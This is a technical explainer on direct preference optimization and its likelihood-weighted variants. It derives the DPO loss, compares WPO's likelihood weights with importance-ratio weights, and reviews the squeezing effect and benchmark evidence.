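# Weighting offline preference pairs by policy likelihood in direct preference optimization

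## How DPO learns a reward from fixed comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and one that the annotator rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores from it, drawing fresh responses from the language model throughout this second stage. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the fresh responses.

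DPO's dataset stays fixed while the model changes, so after some training the pairs may consist of responses that the model would hardly ever write, and in many public datasets the model never wrote them in the first place. Some methods try to compensate by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the current model's probability of the two responses. What such a weight could correct depends on what DPO estimates from the pairs, which a short derivation shows.

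### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

In this literature, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. The chosen response is written y_w and the rejected response y_l.

Both RLHF and DPO usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

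p(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and much of what follows relies on this. The model is an idealization. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences can run in cycles and that annotators differ, and a single reward can't represent either.

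To train a reward model r_φ, developers minimize the negative log-probability of the choices that the annotators made:

L_reward = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))],

with E the average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

The second stage of RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from where it began. Its KL-regularized objective is

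maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the responses y drawn from π.

The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually one already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

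### Deriving the DPO loss

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over responses from π. Now define a new policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not involve π. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy: the reference policy with each response scaled up or down according to its reward.

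As it stands the formula is of little practical use, since Z(x) runs over every response that the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes their difference. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two policies, with no separate reward. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

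L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

This is L_reward with r_φ replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is called the *implicit reward*. It is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less probable. So DPO in effect trains a reward model whose scores come from the language model's own probabilities.

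An example with only two possible responses to a prompt shows the cancellation. Suppose π_ref gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2, the true rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1. Then Z = 0.8 + 0.2e ≈ 1.34, and the optimal policy gives A about 0.60 and B about 0.40. The implicit rewards are log(0.60/0.8) ≈ −0.30 for A and log(0.40/0.2) ≈ 0.70 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z ≈ 0.30, so the gap between them is still exactly 1. Because the implicit reward measures change from the reference, a response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. Here B has the higher reward but remains less likely than A.

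Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that π_ref gives every response some probability. However, the derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, while actual networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO then settles on the reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

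### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss, writing r̂ for the implicit reward, is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

A training step moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, with the σ factor scaling the push. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a factor of 0.5. The factor drops to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

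They call the factor a per-example "importance weight", but it differs from the importance weights discussed below. It depends only on the margin between two implicit rewards. A pair of responses that the current policy would almost never generate gets the same factor as a pair it generates often, if their margins are equal. A small margin can also correspond to a very large change in probability. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, relative to the reference policy.

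The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can improve even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. If the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the difference still grows. This is common in practice, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) discusses. Part of the reason is that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses beforehand. The average implicit reward of those responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which can only fall as the model moves away from the reference. In the paper's experiments, quality at first rose while the chosen responses lost probability and declined only past a certain point, so a falling probability is not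 in itself a sign of failure. However, the lost probability moves to other responses, which may be ones that no annotator has compared.

### Where the responses come from

Data is *on-policy* if the current policy (the model at that training step) generated the responses, and *off-policy* if they came from any other source. *Hybrid* data mixes the model's own samples with responses from other models.

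UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many DPO experiments use, is off-policy for nearly every model trained on it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of Llama 2 and the much weaker Pythia-12B. They picked four models at random to respond to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The full set yields about 340,000 pairs, but DPO experiments often use a reduced version with about 63,000, roughly one per prompt. In *WPO*, which introduced the best-known likelihood-weighted form of DPO, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the reduced version to train a Mistral model and a Llama 3 model, neither of which had generated any of its responses.

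For their hybrid data, Zhou and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train and added a sixth from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored the responses. They used a response with a score of 5 or 6 as the chosen one and a random response scoring at least one point lower as the rejected one. Because the five samples were drawn before preference training, they are on-policy at the first step but become off-policy as the model changes, as any fixed data does.

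Besides the current policy and the reference policy, there is a third, the *data-collecting policy*, which is the model or mixture of models that wrote the responses. Raheja and Pochhi denote it μ. It is easy to confuse with π_ref because the two are the same in the standard recipe, which samples pairs from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains on them. The agent-training pipeline in *OffSeeker* (2026) follows that recipe. The fine-tuned model generates several attempts at each research task, and the developers pair its two best with its two worst, then train the same model on about 21,000 such pairs.

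With UltraFeedback, the two policies are largely unrelated. The reference is a frozen copy of, say, Mistral, and μ is a mixture of 17 other models. Even in the original DPO experiments, the summarization pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity Rafailov and colleagues did not know. In such cases they first fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, which brings π_ref closer to μ without making them equal.

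The DPO loss contains π_ref but not μ. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage because the method works regardless of who generated the samples. This is true of the labels, since under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another does not depend on who wrote them. But μ still determines which responses the annotators compare. The distinction between π_ref and μ also matters for any method that divides by a probability. IS-DPO, the ratio-weighted DPO that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, has π_ref in the denominator on the assumption that π_ref generated the data.

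### Importance weighting

Dividing by the data-collecting policy's probability is the standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. In the form that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply to reward models, the identity for a loss ℓ is

E[ℓ(y)] with y from π = E[(π(y)/μ(y)) · ℓ(y)] with y from μ.

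It holds because the μ(y) in the denominator cancels the frequency with which μ produces y.

Suppose there are two possible responses, A with a loss of 1 and B with a loss of 2. The policy that collected the data writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current policy writes A 40% of the time and B 60%. The average loss under the current policy is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 1.6. Ten responses from the collected data would typically contain eight As and two Bs, for an unweighted average of 1.2, which is too low. To correct this, each response can be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the data-collecting policy, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B. The weighted average is (8 · 0.5 · 1 + 2 · 3 · 2)/10 = 1.6, which matches the current policy's average loss and requires no new samples.

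A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. The prompt's probability and the annotator's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel. In the example, a pair of two Bs would get a weight of 9, and a pair of two As would get 0.25.

The identity holds only if μ can produce every response that π can produce. If the data-collecting policy never wrote B, the data would contain only As, each with a weight of 0.4, and the estimate would be 0.4 instead of 1.6. No choice of weights can recover B's contribution. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally satisfy the condition, since their softmax output gives every token a probability above zero. But in practice, a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not appear among 63,000 pairs. Common sampling settings also break the condition. Zhou and colleagues, for instance,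 sampled their hybrid data with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses had no chance of appearing.

### How researchers measure the results

*Over-optimization* is a fall in true quality as training moves the policy further from its reference. To avoid paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it using a large *gold reward model* in place of human judgement. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies optimized against them. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its reference grew. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. With a weak KL penalty, their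 models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The amount of preference data appears to limit how far the policy can usefully move from its reference. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however large the KL budget.

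Much of the evidence on weighted DPO is reported as a *length-controlled win rate* on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The judge tends to prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own score was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction, then predicts the win rate as if both answers were equally long. With the correction, the two scores were 41.9% and 51.6%.

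## The view that likelihood weights imitate on-policy training

Zhou and colleagues argue that DPO optimizes less well when its pairs are off-policy. Sampling and labelling new responses throughout training would avoid this but would be expensive. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), keeps the old pairs and weights each one to approximate the influence it would have had if the current policy had generated the data.

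### Treating the dataset as a lookup table

The derivation begins by turning the dataset into a labelling function. Given a prompt and two responses, the function returns the chosen response if the dataset contains that pair, and nothing otherwise.

Next comes a thought experiment. Pick a prompt at random from the dataset, draw two responses from the current policy, and look them up. If the function can label the pair, keep it, and otherwise throw it away. Almost every draw would go to waste, because a model has practically no chance of reproducing two stored responses word for word. But nobody has to run the procedure. The two draws are independent, so after enough repetitions each stored pair occurs among the survivors in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x) · π_θ(y_l|x). Multiplying each pair's loss by this product has the same effect as training on the survivors:

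L_WPO = −E[w(x, y_w) · w(x, y_l) · log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))].

For now, w(x, y) is π_θ(y|x). Suppose the policy gives the two responses in one pair probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and those in another pair 0.05 and 0.02. Each pair's weight is the product of its two probabilities, 0.02 for the first pair and 0.001 for the second, so the first pair gets 20 times the weight.

WPO recomputes the weights at every training step but treats them as constants when calculating the gradient. This fits the derivation because the weights stand for how often a pair appears, and DPO on real samples does not differentiate through those frequencies. Constant weights also keep the model from lowering its loss just by shrinking a pair's weight. The loss −log σ(·) is always positive, so if the gradient passed through the weights, the model could lower its loss by making both responses less likely, without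 ordering them any better.

Likelihood weights imitate on-policy training less closely than the derivation implies. In real on-policy training, every prompt could supply the same number of pairs. In the thought experiment, a prompt supplies a pair only when the policy happens to reproduce the responses in the dataset, so some prompts contribute far more than others. When the dataset has roughly one pair per prompt, as in the reduced UltraFeedback, the weights only change how much each prompt counts, because there are no other pairs for the same prompt to weigh against. If one rescaled the weights so that every prompt counted equally, each pair would get a weight of 1 and WPO would reduce to DPO. The weights also lack a denominator to account for how often the data-collecting policy wrote each response, an omission to which Ackermann and colleagues object.

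### From sequence probabilities to usable weights

Raw sequence probabilities are unusable as weights because they vary too much between responses. A 200-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 6 · 10^(−61). If the typical token probability is 0.6, the total is about 7 · 10^15 times larger. In any batch, one pair would therefore receive practically all the weight. Short responses would also almost always receive more weight than long ones, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

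Zhou and colleagues therefore normalize for length, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

w(x, y) = exp((1/|y|) · Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where |y| is the number of tokens and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The two responses above now get weights of 0.5 and 0.6. The price is that w is no longer the frequency in the thought experiment. It mostly preserves the idea that likelier responses should count for more, while greatly compressing the differences. For example, one token with a probability of 0.001 makes a response hundreds of times less likely than an ordinary token would, yet in a 200-token response it lowers the length-normalized weight by only about 3%.

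A second problem remains. Some prompts allow many reasonable continuations, and there the model spreads its probability widely. Even a response that the model has just generated then gets a low weight, so the weight confuses "the model is unsure here" with "the model would not write this". Zhou and colleagues correct for this in two alternative ways, which they call weight alignment. *Greedy alignment* divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position:

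w(x, y) = exp((1/|y|) · Σ_t log[π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / max_v π_θ(v | x, y_<t)]),

with v running over the vocabulary. A response gets the full weight of 1 only if it consists entirely of the model's top choices. *Sampled alignment*, the version that WPO uses by default, divides by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy:

w(x, y) = exp((1/|y|) · Σ_t log[π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / Σ_v π_θ(v | x, y_<t)²]).

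The sum of squares appears because the policy draws token v with probability π_θ(v), and that token's probability is again π_θ(v). If only three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divisor is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the token weights are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Tokens drawn from the policy have an average weight of 1, but WPO uses the geometric mean, which is about 0.89 here. The policy's own samples therefore get weights close to 1, typically a little below it.

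Comparing this position with a more predictable one shows the benefit. The table gives the geometric mean weight of tokens sampled from the policy.

| Next-token probabilities | No alignment | Greedy alignment | Sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Without alignment, on-policy text gets more than twice as much weight at the predictable position as at the open one. Sampled alignment nearly removes this difference.

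The algorithm adds little to DPO and requires no sampling or additional passes through the network. At each step, the current policy and the reference policy process both responses, as in standard DPO. The program computes the two weights, including the sums of squares they require, from the current policy's next-token distributions. It then multiplies the weights together, treats the product as a constant, multiplies the pair's DPO loss by it, and updates the model.

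### Results on UltraFeedback

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO in 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, training both on UltraFeedback with five random seeds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for the Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for the Llama model. Both methods used the same pairs, so the gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points come from the weights alone.

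Averaging over five seeds removes much of the randomness from training, but not the noise from the choice of instructions, because every run answers the same 805. If each verdict were simply a win or a loss, a 24% win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two methods on the same instructions cancels some of this noise, so gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points are unlikely to be due to the choice of instructions alone.

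The comparison of alignment methods is less certain. On the Mistral model, sampled alignment reached 24.4%, greedy alignment 23.0%, and length-normalized weights without alignment 22.0%. The reasoning behind alignment predicts this order, but the differences are small. Taken at face value, the unaligned weights account for only 1.4 of the 3.8 points that sampled alignment gained over DPO, and the correction for the model's uncertainty accounts for the rest.

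The weights also improved results with three other preference losses. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that penalizes deviations from a fixed margin. SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. KTO uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. These methods have little in common beyond training on stored responses, so the problem the weights correct is probably not specific to the DPO loss.

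### Most of the gain comes from the rejected response

The WPO weight treats the chosen and rejected responses alike. In the thought experiment, a pair survives only if the policy produces both responses, so both should matter equally. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained models with only one of the weight's two factors. Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone gave nearly the same results as full WPO, while weighting them by the chosen response alone often gave worse results than unweighted DPO. They concluded that being on-policy matters more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

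This is hard to reconcile with the view that WPO works by imitating on-policy data. If it did, either factor should help, because either should bring the training data somewhat closer to the policy's own distribution. Alternatively, DPO may do some specific damage when it lowers the likelihood of responses that are already unlikely, and the weight on the rejected response may limit this damage. Several groups have since studied such updates, mostly for reasons unrelated to WPO.

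### What happens when DPO pushes down unlikely responses

The logarithm is part of the problem. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the margin as much as raising a chosen response's from 0.01 to 0.1, although it moves only a tenth as much probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore dominate the optimization. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes the likelihood of rejected responses shifting much faster than that of chosen ones, until DPO does little except suppress the rejected responses. Both papers report that probability then moves to responses outside the dataset.

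The softmax function, which turns a network's scores for the possible tokens into probabilities, determines where the lost probability goes. Suppose again that three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the third belongs to a rejected response. A gradient step that lowers the third token's log-probability reduces its score in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It also raises the scores of the other two tokens in proportion to their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second token has become less likely even though the update did not target it, while the token that was already most likely has become more so. This is called the *squeezing effect*.

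The trade-off gets worse as the rejected token gets rarer. The downward push on its score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the push is near its maximum for a very unlikely token, which has hardly any probability to remove. DPO's upward push on the chosen response cancels the side effect only where the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position. It no longer does so once the two responses diverge, because the model then predicts their tokens in different contexts.

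DPO's gradient already includes a σ factor that shrinks as the margin grows. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that it shrinks too late. For moderately easy pairs, where the model assigns a probability of 80% to 99% to the correct preference, the factor is still between 0.2 and 0.01, which leaves a noticeable push on a response that the model is already very unlikely to produce. The factor also starts at 0.5 for every pair, so at first it does not downweight pairs whose rejected response was extremely unlikely before training, whereas WPO's weight is already low for them.

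In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how DPO changed the log-probabilities of responses in Pythia-410M, a small language model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 on average, but also lowered that of chosen responses by 11.90 and of unrelated responses by 27.55. The log-probability of the response made up of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85.

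### Damping only the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy comes close to a test of the alternative explanation. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1 and leaves the chosen response alone:

L_Gate = −log σ(β[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − g · log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

In one version, the gate is g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10)), where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, the same as WPO's weight before alignment. The gate works almost like a switch, since g is about 0.92 when s is 0.15 and about 0.08 when s is 0.05. As in WPO, no gradient passes through the gate. Another version uses the lowest tenth of the token probabilities, because an average over a long response can hide a few very unlikely tokens.

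WPO's weight multiplies the loss of the whole pair, so it reduces what the model learns from the chosen response as well as the rejected one. A gate that scales only the rejected response's log-ratio has a different effect. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log-ratio is 0 and the rejected one's is −20. The margin is then 2, and DPO pushes both responses with a factor of 0.12. A WPO weight of 0.1 reduces both factors to 0.012. A gate of 0.1 reduces the rejected response's factor to 0.045 but raises the chosen one's to 0.45, because it shrinks the margin to 0.2.

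With this gate, the chosen responses on Pythia-410M gained 1.17 in log-probability instead of losing 11.90, and unrelated responses lost only 1.42. The margin was 8.48, smaller than DPO's 14.45. The chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The squeezing effect is therefore real, and a rejected response's likelihood is a workable signal for when to limit the update.

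It is less clear whether this explains WPO's better win rates. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers from gated and ungated models, and the gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. But they used only 30 prompts, so a win rate of 60% could have a standard error of up to 9 points. The size of the problem also varied. On the dialogue data, chosen responses lost 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13 under ordinary DPO. The WPO experiments also trained models of similar size on UltraFeedback, so squeezing may have been mild there too. Fixing the problem also does not require a measure of likelihood. On Pythia-410M, IPO cut the chosen responses' loss to 0.95, and Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit reward to a fixed target, turned it into a gain of 1.03.

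Zhang and colleagues tested a likelihood weight on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes both images and text. Their method scales the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that rises with the response's average token log-probability. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the model scored 71.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 71.1 with DPO and 74.6 with the new method, averaged over five runs. The method also modifies the first stage of supervised training, but in the ablations, most of the improvement came from the weight. Most of the rejected responses came from the model itself, so imitating on-policy sampling should have added little. The weight still helped, which points to a stabilizing effect.

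WPO's weight shrinks as a rejected response loses probability, so this damping could remove some of the push against rejected responses just when it becomes useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined DPO's push on chosen responses separately from its push on rejected ones. Early in training, only the push on chosen responses moved the model towards the study's targets, while the push on rejected responses worked against this. Later, the push on rejected responses began to matter for targets outside the training distribution, and the paper suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

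### Why weighting the chosen response can hurt

The squeezing effect explains why the weight on the rejected response might help, but not why the weight on the chosen response often does harm. The closest argument for that harm comes from reinforcement learning. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained models on stored solutions to mathematics problems. They multiplied the update for each wrong solution by a probability ratio, capped at 1, so that the solution's influence fades as the current policy becomes less likely to write it. They left correct solutions unweighted.

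They argue that the model most needs to learn good responses it is unlikely to write. If such a response has a weight close to zero, its gradient is also close to zero, and the model takes a long time to make it more probable. For a bad response, the same small weight helps, since there is little reason to keep pushing down a response the model no longer writes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 3 8B learned more with this asymmetric rule than with DPO. The setting has clear rewards and no preference pairs, and their unweighted baseline can lower its loss without limit by suppressing bad responses, which DPO's bounded gradient factor partly prevents. But the argument about rare good responses applies to DPO with little change.

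On-policy training seldom lowers the probability of an unlikely bad response or raises that of an unlikely good one, because the policy seldom samples either. WPO's two factors reproduce both effects, but the single-factor experiments suggest that only the effect on bad responses is worth copying. Stored data from stronger models contains good responses that the current policy would take a long time to find, and the weight on the chosen response reduces how much the policy learns from them.

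Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by varying the quality of the responses. DPO's performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and held the rejected ones fixed, but it changed little when they varied the rejected responses and held the chosen ones fixed. This doesn't contradict the finding that weighting by the rejected response matters most, because quality and likelihood are separate properties, and a model may often write bad responses. If most of DPO's benefit comes from good chosen responses, adding a weight that discounts the less likely ones is risky.

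### Whether rejected responses should come from the policy

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion about rejected responses can be tested directly with real samples, and *AIR* (2025) ran such a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each pair in its three datasets contained one response from the model itself (on-policy) and one from another model (off-policy). The on-policy response was always the chosen one in the first dataset and always the rejected one in the second. In the third, scores determined which response was chosen. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model scored 29.39 after training on the third dataset and 23.37 after training on the first. It scored 15.88 after training on the second, the arrangement that Zhou and colleagues' conclusion would seem to favour. Before any preference training, its average on the same benchmarks was slightly higher, at about 16.9.

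The likely reason is that authorship predicted the label. If the rejected response is always the model's own, the model can reduce its loss by moving away from its usual style, regardless of the response's quality. Weighted UltraFeedback pairs don't have this problem, because other models wrote both responses and the weights don't change the labels. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the single-factor result, but it rules out simply using the model's own text as the rejected response.

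*AIR* also found that pairs with a moderate difference in score between the two responses gave better results than pairs with a large one, by 5.42 points on average. This could explain part of WPO's gain without reference to on-policy data or squeezing. Some of the responses that UltraFeedback took from its weakest models are probably both much worse than the responses they are paired with and unlikely under a modern policy. A weight that discounts unlikely rejected responses would then also discount many of the pairs with large score differences. One could test this by comparing WPO with weights based only on the score difference, or by shuffling WPO's weights among pairs with similar score differences and measuring how much of the gain remains.

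## The view that only a probability ratio corrects the data

WPO's weight depends on how likely the current policy is to write a response, but not on how likely the data-collecting policy μ was to write it. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this omission makes the weight incorrect. If the goal is the average DPO loss on pairs from the current policy, and the available pairs come from μ, then importance weighting requires the ratio weight

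[π_θ(y_w|x) · π_θ(y_l|x)] / [μ(y_w|x) · μ(y_l|x)].

WPO uses only the numerator of this ratio, so a pair's influence also depends on how often μ produced it, and the weighted average is generally not the average under either policy. The likelihood weight and the ratio weight agree, up to a constant factor, only if μ gives every response the same probability, which would mean that it writes random strings of tokens.

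Ackermann and colleagues extend the objection to WPO's length-normalized and aligned weights. Alignment divides the weight by a quantity computed from the current policy's next-token probabilities, so the divisor contains no information about μ. They dispute the claim that WPO's weight reproduces on-policy training, but they call it a reasonable heuristic, accept it for data whose source is unknown, and report that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments.

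### What each weight averages over

In their thought experiment, Zhou and colleagues draw from the current policy and look up the draws in a table that lists each stored pair once, rather than starting from samples of μ. The likelihood weight is exact for this procedure. Dividing by μ's probability would be wrong, because the table has no sampling frequencies to cancel.

An example with three possible responses shows how much this matters. Suppose μ generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current policy generates them with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The shares below exclude pairs that contain the same response twice.

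| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs from μ | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Share of pairs from the current policy | 32% | 48% | 19% |
| Likelihood weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Ratio weight | 0.71 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

The pair of B and C gets the lowest weight under likelihood weighting and the highest under ratio weighting. The current policy doesn't generate this pair often, but μ generated it so much less often that each occurrence in the data has to count as several.

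If the dataset contains each of the three pairs once, the likelihood weights reproduce the current policy's shares exactly, while the ratio weights give the pair B and C 51% of the total. If the dataset is instead a large sample from μ, with repeats, the ratio weights reproduce the current policy's shares. The likelihood weights then give the three pairs 54%, 41% and 5%, so the pair B and C counts for even less than it does in the unweighted data.

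Real preference data resembles the table in that two long responses almost never match word for word. But the table covers every possible pair, whereas a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of them, and μ determined which. WPO's raw weights therefore give an on-policy average over only the stored pairs, which can be far from the average over everything the policy would write.

If μ produces some kinds of response more often than others, it can distort this average even without exact repeats. For example, a dataset might contain 100 responses to similar prompts, 90 of them refusals and 10 direct answers, all worded differently, while the current policy refuses half the time. If each kind has equally many possible wordings and both policies spread their probability evenly over them, all 100 responses have the same likelihood weight, so refusals receive 90% of the total. The ratio weight is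 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a refusal and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a direct answer, which gives each kind half of the total, as on-policy sampling would. Because a network generalizes across wordings, 90 different refusals affect it much as 90 copies of one refusal would.

Ratio weights also treat prompts more evenly. For any prompt, their average over pairs from μ is 1, provided that μ can produce everything the current policy can. WPO's raw weights, by contrast, give a prompt more influence when its stored responses are easy for the model to predict. With one pair per prompt, a prompt's ratio weight can still be above or below 1, but these deviations average out over many similar prompts.

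Ackermann and colleagues are therefore right that WPO does not estimate the loss of on-policy DPO, although Zhou and colleagues' weight is correct for a narrower quantity. The ratio's advantage holds on average over the many datasets that μ might have produced, but on a single dataset, a few pairs with very large weights may dominate the estimate.

### Ratio weights on a separate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) uses ratio weights to train the explicit reward model in RLHF. Developers usually fit that model to responses from the SFT policy. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, it fits them best where those responses are common, and more labels on SFT responses do not remove the error elsewhere. OCRM therefore alternates between training the policy against the current reward model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm,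 and refitting the reward model on the stored pairs. In each refit, it weights every pair by the ratio of the updated policy's probabilities to the SFT policy's, and flattens these weights strongly to limit their variance. The refits need no new labels or comparisons, although PPO still generates new responses.

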